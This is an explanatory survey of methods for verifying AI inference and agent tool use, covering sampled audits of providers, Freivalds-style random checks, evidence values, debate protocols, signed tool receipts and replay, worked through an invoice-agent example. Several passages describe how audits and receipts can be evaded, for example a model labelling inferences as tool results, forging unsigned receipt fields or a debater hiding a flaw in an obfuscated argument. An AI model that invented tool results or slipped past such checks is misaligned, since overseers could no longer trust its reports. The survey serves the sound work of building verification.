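A provider could in principle attach a cryptographic proof to each response, but this is far too slow. *TOPLOC* (2025), which proposes a faster check for models whose workings the verifier can inspect, cites the proof system zkLLM as an example. With zkLLM, a 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 days to verify.

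*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that requires proofs for only a few randomly chosen responses. The provider first publishes a cryptographic hash of its model, a short code that commits the provider to that model without revealing the model itself. An auditor then sends requests that look like any other customer's. With every response, the server returns another hash that commits it to a record of how the model chose each token. The auditor reveals itself only after receiving the response, when the server can no longer change its answer or its record, and asks for proof that the record matches the model the provider committed to.

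The proof has to allow for harmless variation. The same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, and one tiny difference may change a token and then all the text that follows, so a word-for-word comparison would fail honest servers. Guo and colleagues instead compare logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before one is chosen. They run a high-precision copy of the model, force it to follow the tokens the server chose, and measure at each step how far its logits are from the server's. They call the spread of these distances the logit distance distribution. The auditor flags a response if the distance exceeds a set limit at too many steps.

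The separation was clear in tests on mathematical and factual questions. The results for LLaMA3-70B were:

| How the server ran the model | Steps with a distance above 0.1 | Requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| As promised | 0.017% | None observed |
| With less precise arithmetic | 1.7% | 5.3% to 9.7%, depending on the questions |
| Replaced by an 8-billion-parameter model | 11% | 42% to 99%, depending on the questions |

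Across the four models tested, the lowest detection rate for less precise arithmetic was 1.3% per request. Guo and colleagues did not test inflated token counts, but they argue mathematically that this kind of cheating is a special case of replacing the model.

Such low detection rates can still be useful because there are many audits. Guo and colleagues give the example of a server that cheats on 10% of requests and a check that catches only 1% of those. Each random audit then has a pd = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of detecting cheating, so about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection. The required number of audits would be the same for a service that handles a billion requests a day.

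Their actual decision rule is less sensitive than the one in this example because it allows up to three flags in a day's 3,000 audits. It allows them because honest requests can trigger false alarms, which they estimate happens fewer than once in 100,000 requests. If a single flag were enough to fail a server, an honest server would fail on about 3% of days and have a 59% chance of failing at least once in a month. With three flags allowed, it almost never fails. But the rule detects the cheating server in the example on only about 35% of days, so the auditor may need several days to catch it. The chance that it goes undetected for a whole month is negligible. A server that replaces the model on 10% of requests would receive far more than three flags on the first day.

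The estimate of the false-alarm rate is the weakest part of the evidence. Guo and colleagues observed no false alarms, but they tested only thousands of honest requests. By the formula for clean audits, 3,000 requests without a false alarm bound the rate at 0.1%. Their estimate is a hundred times lower, and they got it by fitting a statistical model to the extreme end of the data. If the true rate were 0.1%, an honest server would receive about three flags a day and fail on about 35% of days, as often as the cheating server in the example.

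Auditing adds little overhead for a large service. Recording and committing to the logits reduced the server's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. A proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary response, but proofs add little to the total work if the auditor selects fewer than one request in 100,000. At 3,000 audits a day, the service would need more than 300 million daily requests to stay below that rate. A small provider would need the same number of audits, so its overhead per request would be much higher.

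The prototype runs the checking program inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so its proof is not purely cryptographic and the auditor has to trust that hardware. However, the provider doesn't need special graphics chips.

The guarantee depends on three main assumptions: the auditor is honest, the server cannot tell the auditor's requests from other customers', and a dishonest server misbehaves on at least 10% of requests. Guo and colleagues defend the third by arguing that a provider that cheats to save money gains little from cheating rarely. They also argue that such a provider gains nothing by forging its logits, because if it could afford to compute logits closer to the promised model's, it could use them to give better answers. Neither argument applies to a provider that would spend extra to deceive a particular customer, and the study excludes such attacks.

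IMMACULATE audits whether the promised model was run correctly, not whether its answers are true. If the model runs as promised but enters Brandt Logistics's number by mistake, or invents a balance without calling the database, the response still passes. More audits would not catch such errors, because the detection rate for them is zero.

### Rechecking part of a computation

A verifier can also sample from the steps of a computation. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the simple task of adding up the first ten primes. The computer doing the work stores each prime in a Bloom filter, a compact record that can show whether an item is probably in it. The verifier recomputes a random selection of the primes and looks each one up. To stop a cheat from filling the record so that every lookup succeeds, the verifier also looks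 up random values, most of which should be absent.

This catches a computer that skips steps, but not a malicious one that finds all ten primes correctly and then reports a false total, because every lookup still succeeds. To catch the false total, the verifier has to repeat the whole task for a random share of requests and compare the final results.

Dallachiesa and colleagues call the share of answers that the verifier rechecks the "confidence level", which is misleading because the chance of catching an error also depends on how many there are. Rechecking five of the ten primes has a 50% chance of catching a single wrong prime, but if five are wrong, it has a 99.6% chance of catching at least one. A fixed share also requires more reruns as volume grows. Rerunning half of the invoice agent's 10,000 queries would take 5,000 reruns, while 299 audits that find no errors are enough to bound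 the error rate at 1%. However, rerunning half gives each wrong answer that a rerun can expose a 50% chance of being found, compared with about 3% for a sample of 299.

They also propose applying the method to agents that use tools. The verifier would convert the agent's plan into a list of tool calls with their inputs and compare it with the list from a second run. They expect the calls to stay the same even when the agent's explanations vary, but they report no experiments testing this or the cost savings they claim. If the agent makes the same wrong choice in both runs, the lists will match and the comparison won't detect the error.

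*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) measures a system that samples within one response. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the system divides the computation into 163 chunks, always proves two of them and proves three more at random. If one of the other 161 chunks is invalid, the random draw has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of including it. A provider that corrupts one such chunk in every response would have a 95% chance of being caught within 160 audited responses. For a customer who cares about only one of those responses, the audit would have a 98% chance of missing the fault.

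## The case for testing a single answer with random challenges

A customer who has to act on one response learns little about it from an audit of many others, but may be able to test it directly with random challenges. Passing them can justify trusting a single answer if a wrong answer has a known chance of failing each challenge, however its producer responds. If each challenge exposes a wrong answer at least half the time, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. This limit holds regardless of the producer's honesty or usual accuracy.

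The condition is hard to meet because someone has to prove a value of q, the ideal false-pass probability, that holds for every type of error. For some tasks the proof takes a few lines and q is low, but for others q is so close to 1 that random challenges are not worth running, even if the checker never makes a mistake.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the result of a matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices combines the rows of the first with the columns of the second.

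Suppose two workshops order bolts and brackets. Workshop 1 needs two boxes of bolts and one of brackets, and Workshop 2 needs three and four. At the first supplier, a box of bolts costs €5 and a box of brackets €1. At the second, they cost €2 and €6. Multiplying the table of quantities by the table of prices gives the cost of each order at each supplier. An AI agent reports these costs:

| | First supplier | Second supplier |
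|---|---|---|
| Workshop 1 | €11 | €10 |
| Workshop 2 | €19 | €32 |

The last figure is wrong, because 3 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 30. To check the table without recalculating each entry, the checker tosses a coin for each supplier to decide whether to include it. Say the coins include both. The check then has four steps:

1. Add up the prices at the included suppliers. Bolts come to 5 + 2 = 7 and brackets to 1 + 6 = 7.
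2. Multiply the quantities by these sums. Workshop 1 gets 2 × 7 + 1 × 7 = 21, and Workshop 2 gets 3 × 7 + 4 × 7 = 49.
3. Add up the agent's reported costs for the same suppliers, which gives 11 + 10 = 21 and 19 + 32 = 51.
4. Compare the results. Workshop 2 has 49 in one and 51 in the other, so the report fails.

The coins can land in four equally likely ways, and two of them expose the error:

| Suppliers included | From quantities and prices | From the agent's report | Result |
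|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Pass |
| First only | 11 and 19 | 11 and 19 | Pass |
| Second only | 10 and 30 | 10 and 32 | Fail |
| Both | 21 and 49 | 21 and 51 | Fail |

A wrong report fails the check at least half the time, whatever the size of the table. If the report is wrong, then D, the true table minus the reported one, has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row j and column k. The check passes only if the entries of D in the included columns add up to zero in every row.

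Now suppose the coins for all columns except k have been flipped, and the included entries in row j add up to s. If the last coin leaves column k out, the sum stays at s. If it includes column k, the sum becomes s plus the nonzero entry in that column. These two sums differ, so at most one of them is zero, and each occurs with probability 1/2. A wrong report therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. The example shows that it can pass exactly half the time, so q = 1/2.

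Each check uses new coin flips, so a wrong report has at most a 1/2 chance of passing it, whatever happened in earlier checks. If the checker carries out five checks correctly, a wrong report passes them all with probability at most (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3.1%. With four checks the upper limit is 6.25%, so a company that tolerates a 5% chance of accepting a wrong table needs five.

For two matrices with n rows and n columns, five checks take 15/n of the arithmetic of ordinary multiplication, so they save no work when the matrices have only two rows. With 20 rows, Zhang and colleagues count 11,700 operations for five checks and 15,600 for the full product. With 1,000 rows, the checks take 1.5% of the work, and they are as likely to catch a single wrong entry among the million in the product as they are in a smaller matrix. Recalculating one randomly chosen entry would have a one-in-a-million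 chance of finding that error.

The agent can't improve a wrong table's chance of passing by arguing for it, because the checker needs only the quantities, the prices and the report. The agent must finalize the report before the coins are flipped, or it could fit a wrong table to them. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the checker also asks the agent for the intermediate sums, which can help locate an error. An exact arithmetic program recomputes those sums, so a false reply can only make a wrong table more likely to fail.

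### A schedule with 100 requirements

The conference schedule that Zhang and colleagues use as their main example is much harder to check at random. With ten sessions, it must meet 100 requirements. Ten are that each session has an available room and available speakers. The other 90 are that each of the 45 pairs of sessions avoids a room clash and a speaker clash.

If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random draw finds it with probability 1/100, so q = 0.99. To get the chance of accepting a bad schedule down to δ = 0.05, the organiser needs

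n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 passed checks. Reading the whole list takes 100 checks and leaves no doubt.

Random draws perform so badly partly because they can pick the same requirement more than once. Even without repeats, the organiser would have to check 95 of the 100 requirements to reduce the chance of missing a lone conflict to 5%.

The company in the invoice example also needed 299 clean audits to bound its agent's error rate at 1%. That bound can still hold if a few errors go undetected, whereas a single conflict makes the claim about the schedule false.

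| Claim | Random challenge | q | Passed checks needed for δ = 5% | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product of two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns is right | Compare sums over random columns | 1/2 | 5 | About 67 times the work of the five checks |
| A schedule meets 100 requirements | Check one requirement | 99/100 | 299 | 100 checks |
| The 40 invoice amounts behind Brandt's balance are right | Check one invoice | 39/40 | 119 | 40 checks |

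### Spreading an error so that few checks find it

The chance that a random challenge exposes an error depends on the share of possible challenges that the error affects. One wrong entry in a matrix product affects at least half of them, while one conflict in a schedule may affect only one in 100. A checker can sometimes increase this share by asking a different question.

Suppose the invoice agent lists the 40 invoices behind Brandt's balance, but overstates one by €500 and understates another by €500. The total is still right, so comparing totals doesn't reveal the errors, and checking one random invoice finds an error with probability 2/40. The clerk could instead toss a coin for each invoice to decide whether to include it, have the database add up the chosen invoices, and compare the result with the sum of the agent's figures for them. The sums differ whenever the clerk chooses exactly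 one of the two wrong invoices, which happens half the time. By the argument for matrices, any list with at least one wrong amount fails this check with probability at least 1/2. Five such checks, with new coin tosses each time, therefore keep the chance of missing a wrong list below 5%, although the clerk now relies on the database to select and add correctly.

Polynomials can spread an error much further. Exactly one polynomial curve of degree 99 or less passes through any given set of 100 values at 100 fixed positions. Two different such curves meet in at most 99 points, so if one of the 100 values is wrong, the resulting curve differs from the right one almost everywhere. In a number system with a million elements, a checker who compares the two curves at one random point misses the error with probability at most 99 in a million.

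Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checking in the late 1980s as a way to test a program's answer on one input without proving that the program is right on all inputs. The checker runs the program again on related inputs and tests whether the answers are consistent. For example, suppose the program should compute a function with the property f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), in arithmetic that wraps around at some large number. To check the answer for x, the checker draws r at random, runs the program on x + r and on r, subtracts the second result from the first, and compares the difference with the answer for x.

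Taken separately, x + r and r are both completely random inputs. If the program is wrong on 1% of all inputs, its answers for x + r and r are both right with probability at least 98%. When both are right, a wrong answer for x cannot match their difference. A wrong answer for x is therefore inconsistent with the other two answers for nearly every r, even if x is the only input the program gets wrong.

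In this special case, a low error rate is good evidence about a single answer. An auditor could bound the program's error rate with a random sample of inputs, then use the check to extend the result to x, as long as the program doesn't change its behaviour between calls. The clerk who asks about a foreign-currency credit note can't do the same, because no formula connects the answer she gets to the answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

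Probabilistically checkable proofs apply the idea to whole arguments. An ordinary proof may contain one false step among thousands, and a reader who samples a few will probably miss it. A theorem from the 1990s shows that a computer can rewrite any formal proof in a longer format that makes errors easy to find. A checker then needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof. A correct proof always passes, and anything offered as proof of a false statement fails at least half the time. But the method requires a fully formal statement, and rewriting the proof for a schedule with 100 requirements would take far more work than reading the requirements.

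### Adding up the evidence

Zhang and colleagues combine the results of successive checks in a running score, the evidence value, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q. A failed check sets it to zero and ends the review with a rejection. The reviewer accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a target of 5%. The reviewer also rejects the claim if time runs out first, though that rejection doesn't mean the claim is false.

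For a matrix product, the value starts at 1 and doubles with each passed check, so it exceeds 20 on the fifth check and the reviewer accepts. For the schedule, each pass multiplies the value by only 1.0101, so it is 1.22 after 20 passes and doesn't exceed 20 until the 299th. A replay of the invoice agent's tool call has q = 1, which leaves the value unchanged, so the reviewer can't accept however many replays are run.

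Different checks can have different values of q, as long as the reviewer sets each value before the check. The reviewer can also ask the AI system to explain something, which may help in deciding what to check next but doesn't change the evidence value.

To see why the threshold works, suppose the claim is wrong and the current value is M. The next check passes with probability at most q. The value rises to M/q if it passes and falls to zero if it fails. The expected next value is therefore at most q × M/q = M.

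A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value, such as a gambler's money in a game with fair or unfavourable odds. If the gambler starts with €1 and cannot go into debt, the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at €20 and finish with more than €1 on average, which is impossible in such a game. This bound is called Ville's inequality. Applied to the review, it means that a wrong claim has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ.

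The limit covers the whole review, so the reviewer can look at the value after every check and stop as soon as it is high enough, which ordinary audits with a fixed sample size don't allow. The checks also don't have to be independent. The AI system can adapt its replies to everything that has happened so far, as long as the next check still exposes a wrong claim with probability at least 1 − q.

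However, the guarantee covers only one review of one fixed claim. If an agent submits ten different wrong answers in turn and each has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that the reviewer accepts at least one can be as high as 40%.

An evidence value of 32 measures how much the passed checks improve the odds that a claim is right. The resulting odds also depend on how likely the claim was to be right before the review, so they aren't necessarily 32 to 1. Suppose correct matrix products always pass, while wrong ones pass each check exactly half the time. Passing five checks then gives an evidence value of 32, whatever share of the submitted products is wrong. If that share is 1%, only about 0.03% of the products that pass all five checks are wrong, but if it is 99%, about 76% of them are.

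### Bounds from labelled examples

The values of q for the matrix product and the schedule follow from the structure of the task. For most AI outputs, the available evidence is vaguer, such as a second model's score for how well the work seems to be going. Researchers can still get guarantees from such scores by calibrating them on examples with known outcomes.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that work in several steps. A second model scores the agent's run after each step. The method uses labelled runs to estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. This ratio works like an evidence value, except that the evidence counts against the run. If the ratio crosses a threshold, the method flags the run as a failure, and the operator can stop it early.

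The guarantee limits false alarms, which here are flags on runs that would have succeeded, but it doesn't limit how many failed runs go unflagged. Sadhuka and colleagues set the false-alarm limit at 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The method flagged 31% of the successful runs and missed 22% of the failed ones. Users who care more about missed failures can limit those instead by reversing the roles of success and failure.

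In the experiments, a rule that took its threshold from Ville's inequality exceeded the false-alarm limit on two of the three datasets in the main comparison, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. E-valuator avoids this by choosing its threshold from a separate set of labelled runs. That set must include at least 59 successful runs to give 95% confidence that E-valuator will flag at most 5% of successful runs. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% limit.

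Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, come closer to what an auditor wants by limiting the probability that a system releases an answer on a task it cannot reliably solve. The systems they consider generate an answer, then evaluate and revise it until they release it. The method accumulates evidence over several rounds, so a single high score is less likely to trigger a premature release. The operator has to rebuild the pool of reference examples when the generator, the evaluator or the mix of tasks changes.

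Calibrated limits hold only on average, over tasks like those in the examples. Suppose the invoice agent cannot reliably answer 1,000 of a month's questions, including all 50 about foreign-currency credit notes. A method that released those 50 answers and withheld the other 950 would meet a 5% limit, but every clerk who asked about such a credit note would get a wrong answer. A bound derived from the task's structure prevents this because it applies to each wrong answer separately, and it needs no labelled examples. But someone has to prove it for each kind of task, whereas calibration works for any task with enough representative examples.

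### Debates and single-prover protocols

Some theorists are trying to prove such bounds for computations that depend on an oracle, their term for a source that no formula describes, such as a person's judgement, a web search or a reply from another program. In a tool-assisted answer, the tool can be the oracle, and the aim is to check the answer while repeating as few tool calls as possible.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses a second AI system to find the step that needs checking. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out a version for oracles that can give different replies to the same question. The first system states, at each step of the computation, the probability that the next bit is a 1. The two systems then jointly produce a random number that decides the bit, so that neither can control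 it.

The second system can dispute any step, which ends the debate. The verifier then samples only that step, many times, and compares the observed frequency with the stated probability. If the two are close enough, the first system wins. If the second system disputes no step, the verifier accepts the result of the computation.

The main attraction is that the number of samples doesn't depend directly on the length of the computation. The result shows that the verifier's work can grow slowly as computations get longer, but the procedure is far from practical. With the constants that Holland and colleagues give, the verifier needs more than 19 million samples of the disputed step even in the most favourable case their theorems cover. If a tool always returns the same result for the same inputs, repeating the disputed call once would be enough.

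Holland and colleagues also show that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else a debate conveys. For example, a system arguing that a bridge is unsafe could win honestly while choosing evidence that suggests maintenance was neglected, which the verifier never asked about.

The debate protocol relies on the second system to find the error. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that this requires two systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. They also cite work on obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest system builds an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Their protocols use only one AI system, the prover, and a verifier who makes random checks.

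No such protocol can work for every computation. If the result depends on every oracle reply being correct, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore look for special cases in which a few checks are enough.

One is a robust computation, whose result stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's replies are wrong. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every oracle call and its reply.
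2. It sends the verifier a hash that commits it to this record.
3. It gives a cryptographic proof that the computation, using the recorded replies, makes the recorded calls and produces the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and repeats those calls.

If more than a share ε of the replies are false, 2/ε random picks all miss them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. More picks lower this probability further. If the share is ε or less, the false replies can't change the result. The number of calls to repeat is therefore the same for a thousand recorded calls as for a million.

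Suppose an agent runs a classification tool on 10,000 supplier emails, records 6,000 complaints, and reports that most of the emails are complaints. The claim can be wrong only if at least 1,000 of the recorded replies (10%) are false. If the tool gives the same reply each time, repeating 29 randomly chosen calls would then expose at least one false reply with more than 95% probability. The same check would be much less likely to expose a wrong claim if the record showed 5,010 complaints, because ten false replies would be enough to make the claim wrong.

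A sum of invoices is not robust in this sense, because one wrong amount changes the total. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make more tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. They leave open how many realistic tasks would qualify.

The other special case uses polynomials to spread errors. It needs an oracle whose replies all follow a single polynomial of limited degree. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its calls and another that encodes the replies, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at one random point. If the encoded replies are wrong anywhere, the comparison almost certainly fails. For example, if the two sides of the comparison can agree by chance at no more than a billion of the 2¹²⁸ possible points, a single oracle call misses the error with probability below one in 10²⁹.

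Standard mathematics can convert any database into such an oracle, but the random point will usually not correspond to a real record, so the database has to answer a query that combines all its records. An ordinary invoice database or search engine doesn't offer this.

Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols in experiments. The protocols also assume that the verifier has an exact description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. A fixed accounting procedure would meet that assumption, but the invoice agent chooses which tools to call, and nobody has written down what it should do for every question.

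### Answers without a known chance of failure

A critic can fairly object that most open-ended answers have no check that exposes a bad answer with a known probability q. If the clerk asks why Brandt keeps sending reminders, the agent might reply that three invoices are overdue, that a payment failed in February and that Brandt has changed its bank account. No challenge chosen by coin toss would expose a bad explanation of this kind half the time.

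Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. Their guarantees apply only when the claim is definitely true or false and the reviewer can perform the checks. They exclude matters of preference, creative work, contested judgements, claims for which the evidence is unavailable, and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input.

Asking probing questions is no substitute for knowing q. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one model defended an answer while a second questioned it freely and decided whether to accept it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it accepted 67% of the right initial answers unchanged and 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro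 did better when it questioned GPT-5.5 on the same exam, accepting 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones. No one could have predicted either exam result from the first pair's results on GPQA Diamond alone.

One response to the objection is to check the parts of an answer that are either true or false. The clerk could list the three factual claims in the agent's explanation and compare a randomly chosen one with the company's records. If any of the claims is false, the check finds a false one with probability at least 1/3. She would do better to check all three, but random draws might make sense for a report with 500 cited figures, especially if software can combine many figures in one comparison.

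These checks cover only what the agent wrote. A random draw exposes a bad schedule with probability at least 1/100 because every possible conflict breaks at least one requirement on the list. Nobody can write a list of requirements that catches every bad explanation in the same way. The agent might state three true facts and leave out the real reason for the reminders, such as a fourth invoice that Brandt sent to the wrong address. For the claim "this explains the reminders", q is then 1, and passed checks add no evidence. Passed checks can support the narrower claim that the stated facts match the records, so the clerk should report that claim instead.

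## The case for recording or proving every tool call

The software that runs the invoice agent's database queries can record every query the agent makes in a month. An auditor can then check whether the agent queried the database on 31 March without auditing 300 answers. Supporters of this approach argue that sampling is unnecessary for questions a complete record can settle. Auditors can then spend their time on what the record can't show, such as whether the agent asked about the right supplier.

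The argument is strongest when errors are rare. If the agent invents one balance in 10,000 answers, a random sample of 300 will very probably miss it. A program that looks up the record behind each answer checks all 10,000, including the answer the clerk is about to act on.

### How a receipt works

A log written by the model would be little use, because a model that invents a balance can invent a log entry too. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes receipts that the model can't forge. For the Brandt question, the procedure would be:

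1. The clerk asks how much the company owes Brandt Metals, and the agent requests a database query.
2. The harness, not the model, runs the query.
3. The harness creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, a hash of the inputs, a hash of the output, the number of rows and key facts such as the balance. It signs the receipt with a secret key and stores it.
4. The model receives the rows and the receipt's number, but never the key.
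5. The model writes its answer and labels each claim, for example as a tool result or an inference, citing the receipt it relies on.
6. A checking program looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the recorded count and facts with the answer. The clerk sees the answer with a rating of how well the receipts support it.

If the query never ran, the agent has no valid receipt to cite. If the agent wrote €43,100, that figure would not match the €41,300 on the receipt.

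The signature covers less than Basu claims. The published formula includes the receipt's number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but leaves out the row count and the extracted facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change the balance on one without invalidating its signature. An auditor could detect the change only by checking the tool's raw output. Signing every field would fix this.

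### How many errors receipts catch

Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages. The agent's response was correct in 600 of them. The other 1,200 contained deliberately inserted errors, with 200 scenarios for each of six error types.

| Inserted error | Main check | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | Look up the receipt | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found", although the tool returned results | Compare with the row count | 91.3% |
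| A wrong fact | Compare with the recorded facts | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | Compare with the row count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | Use the model's labels and the recorded facts | 82.3% |
| A web address the agent never fetched | Fetch the page again | 78.4% |

The receipt checks added less than 15 milliseconds per response, while fetching web pages again took 200 to 500 milliseconds. The 78.4% figure measures refetching more than receipts.

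The system also flagged 4% of the correct responses. For the invoice agent, that would mean about 400 false alarms a month. Resolving them at ten minutes each would take 67 hours, more than the 50 hours needed for 300 random audits. The company could probably avoid most of this work by following up only on answers that have no receipt at all.

These results are weak evidence about real deployments. Basu is the only author, and the test errors were made by a simple rule, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", so they may be easier to catch than the ones agents make on their own. The system also relies partly on models labelling their own claims. Claude models followed the labelling instructions in about 92% of responses and open-weight models in about 85%. A model that labelled every inference as a tool result could get past the check for inferences, though not the receipt lookup.

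Basu's overall detection rate of 91% is also inconsistent with the rates for each error type. The six types are equally common, so the overall rate should be about 87%. The paper, which studies invented sources, also lists the wrong authors for at least two of the papers it cites.

### Who signs the receipt, and for which claim

A receipt can be trusted only as far as whoever holds the signing key. Basu's method uses the same key to sign receipts and to verify them, so an outside auditor who can verify a receipt could also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a system that signs with a private key and lets others verify with a public one. A separate process does the signing, and its interface offers no way to sign text that the model wrote.

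*Epistemic Guard* also protects the collection of receipts with a Merkle tree. The software hashes each receipt, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top hash remains. Changing or removing any receipt changes the top hash. Anyone who has kept the top hash can confirm that a given receipt belongs to a set of 10,000 using at most 14 other hashes.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) compares receipt schemes by who signs. In some schemes the agent signs its own actions, and in others software controlled by the agent's operator signs them. The paper proposes that the service receiving the request sign instead. If Brandt disputed a payment, a receipt from the bank would carry more weight than one from the company's software.

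A genuine receipt can still be attached to the wrong claim, as when February's balance is cited for an answer about March. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this by hashing together the exact claim, the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the steps that led to the answer. In tests, the system detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps of parts between records. When the citation and the tool log were separate, software caught only 18% of the claims moved to another record, and only 23% when the two shared a run number.

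Commercial services offer only part of this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock service logs activity but does not sign each tool call. Anthropic signs blocks of its models' reasoning so that its software can recognise them later.

### Hardware, proofs and spot checks

Receipts signed by the operator don't help a customer who distrusts the operator. Several stronger methods reduce the need to trust the operator, but each requires the customer to trust someone else.

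| Method | What it shows | Whom the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | A particular program ran unaltered | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the program |
| Web proof | A particular server sent this reply | The notary and the server |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a whole run | The model and its tools ran as stated | The sources of any outside data |
| Commitment with random spot checks | The model probably ran as stated | Whoever set up the system, and the verifiers who do the checks |

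Trusted hardware runs a program in a part of the processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement containing a hash of the program, and the user compares that hash with the expected one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) warns that a matching hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the user learns very little from the hash if the operator keeps the program secret.

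Web proofs suit agents that use other companies' models and tools over the internet. A notary takes part in the encrypted connection and certifies what the server sent. In tests reported in *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), calls with a web proof typically took less than three times as long as direct calls. For public data such as prices, routing the call through trusted hardware often added less overhead. The paper's guarantees assume that outside tools work correctly. They also don't stop an operator from hiding outputs, for example by running the agent five times and showing the customer only the most convenient answer, with a valid proof.

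A zero-knowledge proof lets a user verify a computation without seeing the private data in it. Proving each token separately, as zkLLM does, is very slow. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead produces one proof for an agent's entire run, including the tool results. For each result, it proves either that the tool's program ran correctly or that the data came from a particular web server. For one run of a coding assistant, the proof took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to verify. That delay might be acceptable for settling a dispute, but not for a clerk waiting for a balance. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) notes that a compromised agent can't produce a valid proof of a false statement but can still write false prose, so the user also has to read the statement that the proof covers.

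*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires less work because it checks only part of the model's computation. The provider runs the model and publishes a short code that commits it to the intermediate values in every layer. The verifier then selects some layers and draws values from them at random. For each value, the provider reveals the inputs it depends on, and the verifier recalculates the value from those inputs and the model's weights. The verifier allows small differences because computers round numbers differently.

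Suppose the provider has tampered with a layer that the verifier selects with probability p_ℓ, and a share ρ of the values in that layer are wrong. If the verifier checks k values from each selected layer, the chance of accepting the computation is at most about

1 − p_ℓ[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ].

With p_ℓ = 0.5, ρ = 10% and k = 20, the limit is 56%. If only one value in a million is wrong, it rises to 99.999%. A provider could cause such a small mismatch by altering one value and calculating everything after it correctly.

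In the experiments, TensorCommitments detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. It added 0.97% to the provider's running time for a model with 13 billion parameters, and verification took 12 milliseconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports similar verification times for another method based on commitments. But the formula assumes an honest setup and honest verifiers. Like IMMACULATE, TensorCommitments checks the model's computation but not its tool calls.

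### Replaying the record

An auditor with a complete record can reread it, repeat a tool call or run the whole agent again. Rereading is far faster. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, reloading and checking a stored record took 1.31 milliseconds, while a new run took 16.88 seconds. But rereading only shows that the record is intact and consistent, not that the tool would return the same result again.

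*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) suggests replaying the agent with frozen tool responses so that changes in live data don't cause false alarms. Any differences then come from the agent. However, the agent may make a new call during the replay, for which the record has no response.

Agents vary in how they reach the same decision. In one of Khatchadourian's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 synthetic data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs decided to quarantine a record with a negative price, but only the first called the tool that alerts a human. An auditor comparing only decisions would have missed this difference. Comparing tool names isn't enough either, because two runs can query the same database about different suppliers.

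The experiment also shows how a record can fail. When decisions differed between runs, the logging software replaced the tools' outputs in the logs with empty lists, so Khatchadourian couldn't use those logs to check whether the evidence supported the decisions.

A rented model may give different outputs for identical inputs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that rounding can change with the number of requests the provider processes together, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the record. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that rerunning the model may also require the provider's cooperation.

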